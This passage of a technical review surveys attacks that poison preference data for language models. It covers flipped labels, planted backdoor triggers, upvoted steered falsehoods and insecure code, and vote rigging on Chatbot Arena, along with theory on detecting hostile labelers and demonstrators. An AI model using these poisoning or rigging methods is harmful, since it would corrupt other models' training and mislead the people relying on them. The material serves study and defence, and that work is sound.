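| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 reward model, 44,000 comparisons | 2,000 added | Prefers the planted replies to honest favourites 88% of the time, up from 22% |
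| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Same model, 349,000 Reddit comparisons | 3,500 added | 90%, up from 65% |
| *PoisonBench* | Llama-2-7B, DPO | 3% altered | Mentions of the target rise by 67 percentage points after the trigger |
| *PoisonBench* | Yi-1.5-9B, DPO | 3% altered | Mentions rise by 0.7 points |

The figure of 0.3%, about 90 labels, depends heavily on the dataset. Wu and colleagues explain that the dataset has a limited set of prompts and many near-identical answers, so flipping a few labels can cover most of the data relevant to the target. They also ran the experiment only once because it required so much computation. When they attacked reward models for simulated robots, flipping 5% of the labels succeeded about 60% of the time on one task, but on two others even flipping 10% succeeded only slightly more than half the time.

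A standard accuracy test would have missed the attacks on FLAN-T5. On ordinary comparisons from the smaller dataset, the clean and poisoned reward models both matched human labels 71.8% of the time. In most of the experiments, one round of training a language model with the poisoned reward model was enough to double how often the language model produced the replies the attacker wanted.

Larger models were not consistently safer. In *PoisonBench*, the average effect fell from 67 points in Llama-2-7B to 12 in Llama-2-13B, but in the Qwen-1.5 family it rose from 37 points at 4 billion parameters to 82 at 14 billion. The attack had almost no effect on Yi-1.5-9B, but a different attack with the same share of data might still work on that model.

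These studies described their attacks by the share of data that was hostile, and *PoisonBench* reported a log-linear relation between that share and the attack's effect. But if the dataset's size stays fixed, doubling the share also doubles the number of hostile examples, so nobody can tell whether the share or the number matters.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). The number of hostile documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed almost the same, although the largest model was trained on more than 40 times as much clean text as the smallest. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model. Backdoors are probably a favourable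 case for the attacker, because clean text rarely contains the trigger and so does little to correct what the model learns about it. Similarly, more honest votes on other subjects would not help in the medicine example.

### Votes from ordinary users

The attackers described so far can alter the training data or add to it directly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with much less access, an ordinary chatbot user who can only write prompts and vote answers up or down. This user can steer the model so that it sometimes states a falsehood, then upvote the falsehood. If the company later trains on these votes, other users may get the false answer without any steering.

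Hillel and colleagues simulated this with Zephyr-7B, an open model. The training set had 2,000 examples, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public preference dataset. They mostly trained with KTO, which learns from separate upvotes and downvotes instead of paired comparisons. One target was a false claim that an invented animal exists. The model chose this claim in 5% of two-option questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

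The number of hostile votes again mattered more than their share. For false financial news, the model chose the false option 34% of the time with no hostile votes and about 81% of the time with 200 among 2,000 examples. With only 100 hostile votes mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, it still chose the false option 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the hostile votes all move the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and does not counteract them. That fits the result for linear models, where votes on pairs that do not differ in the attacker's chosen feature add nothing to that feature's total.

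Two-option questions overstate the attack's usual effect. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news, even when 40% of 5,000 training examples were hostile. In a preliminary run with 5,000 hostile examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. One person could plausibly cast 200 votes, but casting 5,000 would probably take many accounts or a script.

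Code was the exception. After 200 hostile examples, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming requests. Hillel and colleagues think this was easier to teach because the model could already write the code insecurely, and training only had to make it do so more often, whereas the invented animal contradicted what it had already learned.

The attack was also much weaker under DPO. The model chose the false claim about the animal in 11% of two-option questions and stated it in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those under KTO, which seems inconsistent with the KTO figures of 51% and 65%. They tested DPO with only one dataset size and one share of hostile data, so the test provides little evidence about how the effect would grow with more votes.

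### Rigged votes on a model leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes to give each language model a score, and publishes the ranking. A high rank is valuable publicity, so developers have a motive to cheat.

The obvious way to promote a model on Chatbot Arena is to recognise its answers and vote for it whenever it appears. But the site has more than 190 models, so any one of them appears in only about 1% of comparisons. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that moving up one place this way takes more than 10,000 votes for a low-ranked model and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one.

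Min and colleagues found a strategy that needs far fewer votes, improving a model's rank with hundreds. It uses every vote, because the Bradley-Terry scores are all fitted together and a vote on any pair can affect every model's position. For instance, a vote against the model one place above the target can lower that rival's score enough for the target to pass it. In simulations based on 1.7 million past votes, 20,000 rigged votes, only slightly more than 1% of the total, raised the target models by about ten places on average, compared with four for the simpler strategy. Even when the target model never appeared in the new comparisons, it rose by five or six places.

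Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the target's gain by only about one place. Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past win rates helped somewhat, but the target still gained six or seven places at the strictest setting tested. This filter compares each vote with scores based on earlier votes, so it also removes honest votes for a model that wins unexpectedly.

The simulated targets started at about 92nd place out of 129 on average. Where many models have similar scores, a small change in score can move a model several places, so ten places may correspond to a small difference in estimated quality. The main results also assume the attacker knows which models wrote the answers. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, where the attacker had to guess this from the text, targets rose about five places if the attacker had the full voting history and about three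 with only the public scores. Min and colleagues warned Chatbot Arena in September 2024 and did not cast rigged votes on the live site.

### From experiments to deployed systems

The largest models in the preference-poisoning experiments had 14 billion parameters, and most had about 7 billion. Souly and colleagues' results give some reason to think that size alone won't protect larger models, but their largest model was also small by current standards. Hillel and colleagues also tried the steering step on a stronger model, GPT-5, which produced the planted falsehood in 43% of attempts, but they could not retrain it on the resulting votes.

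The theory assumes attackers who know almost everything, including the honest votes, the features and the training method. This assumption suits a guarantee, because a defence that withstands such an attacker also withstands weaker ones. But it may greatly overstate what a hired labeler can do after seeing a few hundred comparisons.

Companies also train their models in more stages than these experiments used. Most of the experiments had one round of training on a fixed set of comparisons, with no step to remove duplicates, cap the votes from one account or check a sample by hand. Any of these steps could weaken an attack that relies on a few hundred similar votes. Later training on other data might also weaken a planted preference, or leave it in place if the later data don't cover the subject. Hillel and colleagues note that they could not test the safeguards in commercial systems.

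Companies update their models using user votes. Hillel and colleagues give OpenAI as an example, citing its April 2025 post about an update that made GPT-4o too eager to please. Some users also reward bad behaviour without intending to change the model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real chat in which someone praised answers they got by bypassing the model's safety rules.

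Vetting labelers solves at most part of the problem. The checks on OpenAI's contractors, described earlier, look for signs that an AI did the work, and a targeted attacker who reads every pair carefully would show none. Wu and colleagues add that even manually checking suspicious votes may not reveal whether they are hostile, because preferences are subjective and an unusual vote may reflect a sincere opinion.

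## When honest and hostile evidence cannot be told apart

The learners in those experiments had few defences, and stronger defences would have resisted some of the attacks. But no learner can detect a hostile source that supplies exactly the evidence an honest person with different preferences would. Researchers have proved versions of this for a single demonstrator, for reported rewards and for groups of labelers. Each proof assumes that the learner lacks certain knowledge, but real developers have some of it.

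### One person, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R, which describes what they want, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy, so their behaviour is π = p(R). The planner covers skill, bias and carelessness, and it can also cover malice, since a saboteur can be modelled as a planner that turns the owner's reward function into the policy that scores worst on it.

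The learner sees only π and has to work out R. Suppose option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 0. A planner that maximises this reward picks A. Now reverse the reward, so that A is worth −1 and B is still worth 0. A planner that minimises the reversed reward also picks A. In general, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as p would treat its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

so the pair (−p, −R) fits the behaviour exactly as well as (p, R).

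Their first theorem establishes a stronger result: for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof is to let p ignore its input and always output π. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function without some assumption about the planner. More demonstrations don't help, because the theorem already assumes the learner knows what the person would do in every state.

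A learner that confuses R with −R may choose the worst action available. The ambiguity in ordinary IRL is milder, because it is between rewards that have the same best policy. A learner that picks the wrong one still acts well as long as the environment stays the same.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and a learner could do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

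- The person wants nothing and follows π regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person has the negative of that reward and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program for any of these absurd explanations needs only a description of π and a few extra lines. Every correct explanation also contains a description of π, since running its planner on its reward produces π, so no explanation can be much shorter than the absurd ones. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't remove the problem.

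Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how far the person falls short of their own goals in every situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true explanation also has to take a position on what counts as rational, since cultures differ on this.

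The true explanation is long for these reasons, but π is long too. If behaviour comes from something like wants and planning, the shortest description of π may specify the true reward and planner. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer than the true one, and choosing the simplest explanation would rule them out.

The problem of opposite rewards remains even if the conjecture is false. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes two negations, so the programs for the two pairs have nearly the same length. A learner that always chose the shorter program would be relying on a difference of a few symbols, and which program is shorter could depend on the programming language. If the demonstrator were a saboteur, the learner would probably choose wrongly, because "wants staples and makes them" is, if anything, simpler than "knows the owner wants paperclips and does the opposite".

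### A single hostile demonstrator

In the earlier assistance-game example, a saboteur makes two staples although the owner wants paperclips. The robot has two explanations. Either the demonstrator is honest and the owner wants staples, or the demonstrator is hostile and the owner wants paperclips. Suppose the robot starts with a 10% probability that the demonstrator is hostile and thinks staples and paperclips equally likely to be what the owner wants. By Bayes' rule, the probability of staples after the demonstration is

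(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

After a thousand more staples, the probability of honesty is still the 0.9 that the robot started with, because both explanations predict every staple equally well.

Random errors in the demonstrations don't help distinguish honest demonstrators from hostile ones. In a single Boltzmann choice, the probabilities depend only on β times the rewards, so β = 2 with reward R gives the same behaviour as β = −2 with reward −R. A modeller who allows negative β to represent saboteurs can still learn how much the demonstrator cares about the choice, but not which option is better for the owner.

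The saboteur can try to teach the machine any other reward R′, not just the exact opposite of the owner's, by acting as an honest person with reward R′ would.

Opposite rewards can also explain the same behaviour when the planner is perfectly rational. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong poker hand and matches Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is stronger. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help an observer tell which motive she has, but only if the observer already assumes a good deal about how people think.

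People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about likely rewards and reasonable planning that did not come from observation alone. If the robot in the staple example were told that the owner ran a paperclip shop, it might start with a 95% probability that the owner wants paperclips. The same demonstration would then raise the probability that the owner wants staples only from 5% to about 32%, so the robot would still make paperclips.

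Standard IRL usually assumes that the planner is Boltzmann-rational with β above zero. Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how far a demonstrator can depart from each common model before the learner draws faulty conclusions (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Even a correct model of an honest person may not be enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that when people discount the future hyperbolically, as psychologists think many do, IRL generally can't infer enough about their reward to find the right policy.

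### The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards

A learner might hope to do better if people reported rewards directly. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study a learner that receives a reward in each state it visits, where some of these rewards may be false. They mostly have faulty sensors and misled supervisors in mind, but a hostile person who scores each state fits the same model. Every state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C_s turns it into the reward the learner sees:

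observed reward in s = C_s(R(s)).

Regret is how much less total true reward the learner earns than the best policy would have. The theorem assumes that every reward function and every corruption function is possible. Under that assumption, no policy can have a worst-case regret less than half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, in which good states are bad and the corruption hides the change:

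R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x).

The observed reward in the mirror world is C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))), which equals C_s(R(s)). The learner observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. At each step, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. If its expected total true reward over t steps is G in the original world, it is t − G in the mirror world.

Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the original world. The highest total in the mirror world is t − m. The learner's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. Applying this to the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem, because that gap is the largest regret any policy can have.

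Suppose a robot divides 100 steps between a kitchen and another room. One room has a true reward of 1 per step and the other has 0. Spending 80 steps in the kitchen gives a regret of 20 if the kitchen is the good room and 80 if it isn't. Splitting the steps equally guarantees a regret of 50, and no other plan guarantees a lower regret.

The theorem is about what a robot can guarantee, not how well it does on average. A robot that believes its observations will do well if all of them are true. But it can't tell from the observations whether they are, and an attacker can choose a case in which some are false.

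### Safe states, a cap and feedback from elsewhere

Everitt and colleagues then limit which states can be corrupt and how many. Some states may be safe, meaning the learner knows their rewards are accurate, such as a laboratory where engineers have checked the equipment. At most q of the remaining states are corrupt.

The cap alone doesn't protect ordinary learners. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with 100 states, at most two of them corrupt and none known to be safe, where the learner can move to any state and stay there. Two learners lose 0.99 of a possible 1 per step in the long run. One maximises observed reward. The other is a Bayesian learner that models the corruption and tries to correct for it, but it has no evidence about which states are corrupt, so it settles on the state that looks best. An attacker needs one false reward to make a nearly worthless state look best and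 another to hide the truly best state.

Choosing at random among all the states with a high observed reward works much better, limiting the average loss in the same example to about 0.26 per step. This method relies on good states being common, so that two false rewards can affect only a few of the choices. The learner still doesn't find out which rewards are false.

To find out, the learner needs a way to contradict a false reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing challenges a corrupt state that appears excellent. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which a learner in state s can receive a report about another state s′. A corrupt state may give false reports about any state, and the others give only true ones. The learner must also be able to get from any state to any other. Under these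 conditions, it can learn the entire true reward function in a finite expected time if, for every state s′,

- it can observe the reward of s′ from at least one safe state, or
- it can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

A report from a safe state is correct by definition. If at most q states are corrupt, then at least q + 1 of the reports from 2q + 1 states give the true value, so the majority is right. For example, if up to three states may be corrupt, reports from seven states are enough. Under the same condition, the Bayesian learner's average regret falls to zero over time.

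The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. One of the paper's examples has two states, at most one of which is corrupt. The learner observes from each state that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. If either value were false, both states would have to be corrupt, so two reports of each value are enough for the learner to accept it. If the reports had disagreed, the learner could not have told which was true.

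Everitt and colleagues use the condition to compare sources of evidence. Stories can describe almost any situation and reach the learner almost anywhere, so they can supply many reports about each state. A supervisor who carefully evaluates situations in the laboratory provides a safe state. An assistance game is less secure, because a person's actions mainly give evidence about nearby states. In their example, a human is trying to leave a room, but a robot in that room misperceives the action and always sees the human trying to stay. The human ends up in the other room half the time, so the robot concludes that the human likes the first room but is bad at staying, and it stays in the wrong room permanently.

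The guarantee carries over to hostile people only if the learner counts the people who made the reports, not the places where it receives them. A sensor fault may affect only one room, but a liar can tell the same lie everywhere. If one person wrote all the stories, reading them in seven places would give the learner seven copies of one report. The theorem also requires every report from an uncorrupted state to be exactly right, but honest people disagree and make mistakes.

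### Five hostile labelers out of ten

Suppose ten labelers judge many pairs of answers. Honest labelers choose the better answer 75% of the time. The learner is given this rate and the identity of the labeler behind each vote, and it can collect any number of votes.

In the first world, the true reward is R. Labelers 1 to 5 are honest. Labelers 6 to 10 are hostile and vote as honest people would if the reward were −R, so they choose the worse answer 75% of the time.

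In the second world, the true reward is −R. Labelers 6 to 10 are honest, while labelers 1 to 5 are hostile and vote as honest labelers would if the reward were R.

Every labeler votes with the same probabilities in both worlds, so any dataset is equally likely in both. A learner that recovers R with probability 80% in the first world will also output R with probability 80% in the second, where R is wrong. No learner can therefore be right more than half the time in both worlds. If more than five labelers are hostile, five of them can vote this way while the rest vote honestly, so the limit applies whenever half or more may be hostile.

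If six labelers favour one reward and four favour its opposite, the learner can side with the six only if it assumes that most labelers are honest, because the votes would look the same if the six were hostile. Under that assumption, learning is possible whenever fewer than half of the labelers are hostile, and Datar and colleagues' ranking algorithm reaches this limit.

Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification*, estimate the error rate of each of n labelers from how often the labelers agree. But the data would have the same distribution if every error rate p were replaced with 1 − p and every correct answer with its opposite. They rule out this alternative by assuming that the average error rate is below 1/2 − 1/n.

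Assuming that the average error rate is below 50% is different from assuming that most labelers are honest. Suppose 60 of 100 labelers are honest and wrong 25% of the time, while the other 40 always give the wrong answer. The average error rate is 55%. If the correct answers were reversed, the same labels would imply that the 60 are wrong 75% of the time and the 40 are always right, for an average of 45%. A learner that assumes an average below 50% will therefore choose the reversed answers, whereas one that assumes an honest majority will choose the correct ones.

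Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) prove a similar limit for a broader problem in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*. Each participant reports a cost function, such as how far they would have to travel to each possible meeting place, and an algorithm looks for the option with the lowest total cost to the honest participants. If half or more of the participants may be Byzantine, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an answer within any fixed distance of the right one.

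When fewer than half of the participants are Byzantine, recovery also depends on how much the honest ones agree. With ten participants, of whom up to three may be Byzantine, finding the right place exactly requires that any four members of a group of seven would choose the same place as all seven. Real people rarely agree that closely. If the choices of the four and the seven are at most a distance ε apart, an algorithm can still get within 2ε of the right place.

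### Breaking the tie in practice

Prior knowledge of human values can break the ten-labeler tie. Suppose the learner is 99% sure that an answer recommending a fatal dose of a medicine is the worse one. If labelers 6 to 10 mostly vote for that answer, the learner can be nearly certain that they are the hostile group and interpret their votes on every other question accordingly.

The five hostile labelers can get around the learner's prior knowledge by voting honestly about the fatal dose and reversing their votes only on questions where the learner has no strong expectations. The two worlds again produce identical data, but their rewards are now the same for the dose and differ on those other questions. Prior knowledge protects the learner on the questions it covers, and on others only if attackers can't tell which questions it covers.

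Test questions with known answers, which *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) describes as a common check on new workers, have the same weakness. Hiding them among the ordinary questions throughout the job is safer than asking them only at the start, but catching an attacker who reverses few votes takes many of them. A labeler who reverses every vote would get about 37 of 50 test questions wrong, compared with 12 or 13 for an honest labeler. Someone who reverses only a tenth of their votes would get about 15 wrong, well within the normal range for honest labelers. The expected difference would reach two standard deviations only after about 300 test questions.

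Some judgments have no correct answer to check them against. A developer can test whether a labeler notices a false date, but not whether the labeler sincerely prefers one of two polite refusals. A hostile labeler who answers factual questions honestly and lies only about value judgments would pass every factual test.

When half the labelers are hostile, knowing who cast each vote and having many votes from each person doesn't help the learner tell which half is honest, because the learner in the ten-labeler argument already had both. This information does help when fewer than half are hostile. In the first section's example, hostile voters with 40% of the votes could make B win by always choosing it. If the learner could estimate each person's rate of choosing A, the median rate would still be about 75%, the same as among honest voters.

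Many datasets don't allow this. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) describes large preference datasets as often anonymous or too thin for each labeler, and uses the time people take to answer as additional evidence. A hostile labeler could of course choose how long to wait. In January 2024, Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each, according to Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*

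With so few votes per person, a learner can go wrong even if everyone is honest. Suppose 70% of users prefer A with a reward gap of 2, and 30% prefer B with a gap of 6. About 62% of single votes then go to A, although B has the higher average reward. A population in which everyone mildly prefers A could produce the same votes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that no method can reliably rank options by average reward from anonymous comparisons when people's rewards differ in this way. Knowing that the same person gave two of the labels is enough to improve on DPO, though not to recover the average exactly.

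Aiyer and Shao calculate how many times each person must repeat a comparison to make the ranking recoverable. The number grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average reward between any two options, so halving Δ adds a roughly constant number of repeats. Their result assumes honest answers, but a hostile person can be as consistent over ten repeats as an honest one.

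Labeler identities are more useful when the learner also has outside information about the labelers. An employee whose work a company has checked for years is less likely to be hostile than someone using an account created yesterday, even if their votes look equally sincere. If the learner knew that labeler 3 was honest, the two worlds would no longer be equally plausible, and a small set of trusted data can have the same effect.

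## Inferring each source's type along with the reward

With a few trusted answers, a learner can find out how far to believe a labeler and then use that labeler's votes on other questions. Suppose honest labelers match known answers 80% of the time, reversed labelers match them 20% of the time, and one labeler in ten is reversed. A new labeler answers six questions with known answers and gets five wrong. An honest labeler would produce that exact record with probability 0.8 × 0.2⁵, or about 0.00026. For a reversed labeler the probability is 0.2 × 0.8⁵, about 0.066, which is 256 times as high. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this labeler is reversed is

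(0.1 × 256) / (0.1 × 256 + 0.9) ≈ 0.97.

The learner can now treat this labeler's vote for one option as evidence for the other. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be better before the vote. If the labeler votes for A, B is better with probability 78%. A vote for B from an honest labeler would have made that probability 80%. A filter that removed bad labelers would have discarded this information.

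### Estimating types and rewards together

Preference datasets often contain few known answers or none, and the learner then has to judge labelers by how well they agree with each other. Joint inference gives each source i a hidden type z_i, such as honest or reversed, and looks for the reward r and the types z that best explain all the data:

P(r, z | data) ∝ P(r) · Π_i [P(z_i) · P(data from i | r, z_i)].

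The last factor multiplies the probabilities of everything source i did, given the reward and that source's type. With 100 labelers and two types, there are 2^100 ways to assign types, too many to check, so most methods alternate between two easier problems. They hold the reward fixed and estimate each labeler's type as if the current reward gave the correct answers. Then they hold the types fixed and refit the reward, giving large weight to reliable labelers' votes, no weight to coin-flippers' votes and negative weight to reversed labelers' votes. They repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene used an algorithm of this kind, expectation-maximisation, in 1979 to estimate observers' error rates.

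Suppose labelers 1 and 2 nearly always agree, and labeler 3 nearly always contradicts them. A learner that starts from the majority's answers soon concludes that labeler 3 is reversed. But the votes fit equally well if labeler 3 is honest, the other two are reversed, and every correct answer is the opposite of the majority's. This is the ambiguity between planners and rewards again, and only the prior separates the two explanations. If one labeler in ten is reversed, the first has a prior probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 and the second 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, so the learner ends up 90% sure of the majority's answers. It is just as sure when those answers are wrong because labelers 1 and 2 are working together to mislead it. The alternating steps only improve on their starting point, so a learner that starts from labeler 3's answers could get stuck on the less likely explanation.

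### Crowd-BT and mixtures of voters

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, extended the Bradley-Terry model to labelers of different quality. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives each labeler k a number η_k between 0 and 1:

P(k prefers A to B) = η_k · σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η_k) · σ(r_B − r_A),

where σ is the logistic function. A labeler with η = 1 is an ordinary Bradley-Terry voter, one with η = 0.5 flips a coin, and one with η = 0 swaps the two probabilities. If reliable voters choose A 75% of the time, a labeler with η = 0.9 chooses it 70% of the time and a labeler with η = 0.1 chooses it 30% of the time.

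When each item appears in only a few comparisons, the fit can fail because an item that won its only comparison gets an infinitely high score. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes the remedy in Crowd-BT. Chen and colleagues add an imaginary item and an imaginary perfect labeler, who compares it with every real item and records one win and one loss each time. This pulls extreme scores towards the rest, but it can't be used to tell which labelers are reversed. Because the added wins and losses balance, replacing every reward r with −r and every real labeler's η with 1 − η leaves the fit equally good.

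In *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019), the labeler's quality multiplies the reward gap instead:

P(k prefers A to B) = σ(γ_k · (r_A − r_B)).

This is Boltzmann choice with a separate rationality parameter γ for each person, which can be negative. The two models describe different kinds of carelessness. In Crowd-BT, a labeler with η = 0.9 picks the worse answer about one time in ten even when the other is far better, as might happen if they sometimes click the wrong button. A labeler with γ = 0.5 makes many mistakes on close pairs and almost none on easy ones. A large negative γ describes a saboteur who can reliably tell which answer is better and votes for the other.

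Because γ can pass through zero, the learner can adjust each γ gradually instead of searching through possible sets of hostile sources. Jin and colleagues show that finding the best scores with the γ values fixed is a convex problem, as is finding the γ values with the scores fixed, but finding both together is not. Their algorithm alternates small steps on each, and their theorem guarantees success only from a starting point close enough to the truth. Reversing all the scores and all the γ values leaves the fit unchanged, so starting close to the reversed solution would lead to that solution instead. On real data, the method ranked English texts by difficulty and countries by population better than earlier methods did, but people doing these tasks have little reason to lie, even though they make mistakes.

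Both models require a record of who cast each vote. *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (Suh, Tan and Zhao, 2016) studies a simpler mixture, where each vote comes from a faithful voter with probability η and otherwise from a voter who swaps the two options' probabilities of being chosen. If η is known, the correction described earlier for randomly flipped votes can undo the mixing.

Hostile votes increase the amount of data the learner needs. Suh and colleagues prove that the number of votes needed to identify the best K items grows in proportion to 1 / (2η − 1)², and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The learner needs about nine times as many votes when a third are hostile as when none are, and about a hundred times as many when 45% are hostile. If the hostile third instead chose between the two options at random with equal probability, the learner would need about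 2.25 times as many.

When η is unknown, the learner must first estimate it, using a technique that separates mixed populations. The number of votes known to be enough then grows with 1 / (2η − 1)⁴, so a factor of 9 with known η becomes 81. Suh and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid this increase. Whether or not η is known, they assume it is above one half, because a learner can't distinguish a 30% hostile share from a 70% one with the scores reversed.

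### Demonstrators with different skills

Demonstrations call for a richer type than votes, since a person may be good at washing dishes and bad at vacuuming. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, therefore estimate a separate level of expertise for each person in each state. Their method, ILEED, learns a policy directly instead of a reward. It represents a state s by a list of numbers f(s), roughly the skills that the state calls for, and a demonstrator i by a list ω_i of how good that person is at each. The expertise is ρ = σ(f(s) · ω_i), which lies between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator acts according to

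P(a | s, i) = ρ · π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions),

where π* is the best policy. If there are four actions and π* always turns left, a demonstrator with ρ = 0.6 turns left 70% of the time and takes each other action 10% of the time. ILEED fits the policy, the states' skills and the people's abilities all together, by maximum likelihood.

ILEED can greatly outperform standard imitation when experts are rare. In a simulated grid world with obstacles, one demonstrator out of ten followed a trained policy 99% of the time and the other nine did so 1% of the time, with all ten acting randomly otherwise. ILEED's policy earned 0.91 out of 1, while standard imitation earned 0.18. The improvement was smaller with data from six people who used a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the strongest imitation baseline. Beliaev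 and colleagues also applied ILEED to chess endgames, with players sorted into five groups by rating. Estimated expertise rose with each rating group, but only from 0.921 to 0.933.

Those experiments used a single expertise level per person, because varying it by state didn't help. Varying it did help in a test with three simulated demonstrators who were each expert at one of three tasks. When they were nearly random at the other two, ILEED scored 0.70 and the best demonstrator 0.44. When all three were expert at every task, ILEED scored 0.89 and the demonstrators 0.94, so the extra flexibility somewhat lowers performance when expertise doesn't vary.

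ILEED does not model malice. Its lowest possible expertise is random behaviour, but a saboteur who always picks the worst of four actions does much worse than random. At best, ILEED can set a lone saboteur's expertise ρ near zero and ignore them. If six of ten demonstrators sabotage the task in the same way, ILEED fits the data better by treating those six as experts and the four honest people as random, so it learns the sabotage.

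Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, extend the idea to IRL. In their method, IRLEED, all demonstrators share a true reward r, but demonstrator i acts on a biased version r + ε_i and chooses actions with precision β_i ≥ 0. The bias is the demonstrator's error about the goal, and a higher precision means they act more consistently on their biased reward. Each training round fits a policy for every demonstrator and then updates r, giving more weight to precise demonstrators.

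Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that ordinary IRL, if it pools equal amounts of data from everyone, can only match the average demonstrator. In grid worlds with varied simulated demonstrators, IRLEED's policies earned 30% more on average than those from ordinary IRL. They also tested it in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft game, with demonstrators who were both biased and erratic. IRLEED earned 1.28 times as much as the best demonstrator there, while the IRL algorithm it builds on earned 0.68 times as much. A high score in the game is weaker evidence that IRLEED recovered the reward. They checked how well it did so only in the grid worlds, and they give no guarantee that it will.

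IRLEED could represent a saboteur as someone with a bias of −2r, which turns the shared reward r into −r, but it isn't designed to look for saboteurs. The basic model could also set the shared reward to zero and explain each person's behaviour entirely by their own bias, so Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise the square of the bias. Suppose ten people are equally precise and the learner recovers the reward each of them acts on. If the reward for some outcome is 1 for eight of them and −1 for two saboteurs, the shared reward with the smallest penalty is the average, 0.6. With six saboteurs, it would be −0.2. The penalty therefore amounts to assuming that most people want roughly the right thing.

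### Choosing whom to ask

A learner that knows how reliable people are can also choose whom to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that the most reliable person is often not the best choice. Suppose A is worth 0.4 more than B. A nearly perfect teacher always picks A, so the learner finds out that A is better but not by how much. A Boltzmann teacher with β = 1 picks A about 60% of the time, and over many questions the learner can infer the size of the gap from that percentage.

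In Barnett and colleagues' method, the learner chooses the teacher for each question by calculating whose answer would, on average, make its estimate of the reward most accurate. In a simulation of restaurant recommendations with 21 teachers whose rationality β ranged from 0 to 4, this method beat always asking the most rational teacher, asking one at random and always asking a teacher with β = 1. The learner first asked highly rational teachers to find out which features were good or bad, then less rational ones to find out how good or bad those features were.

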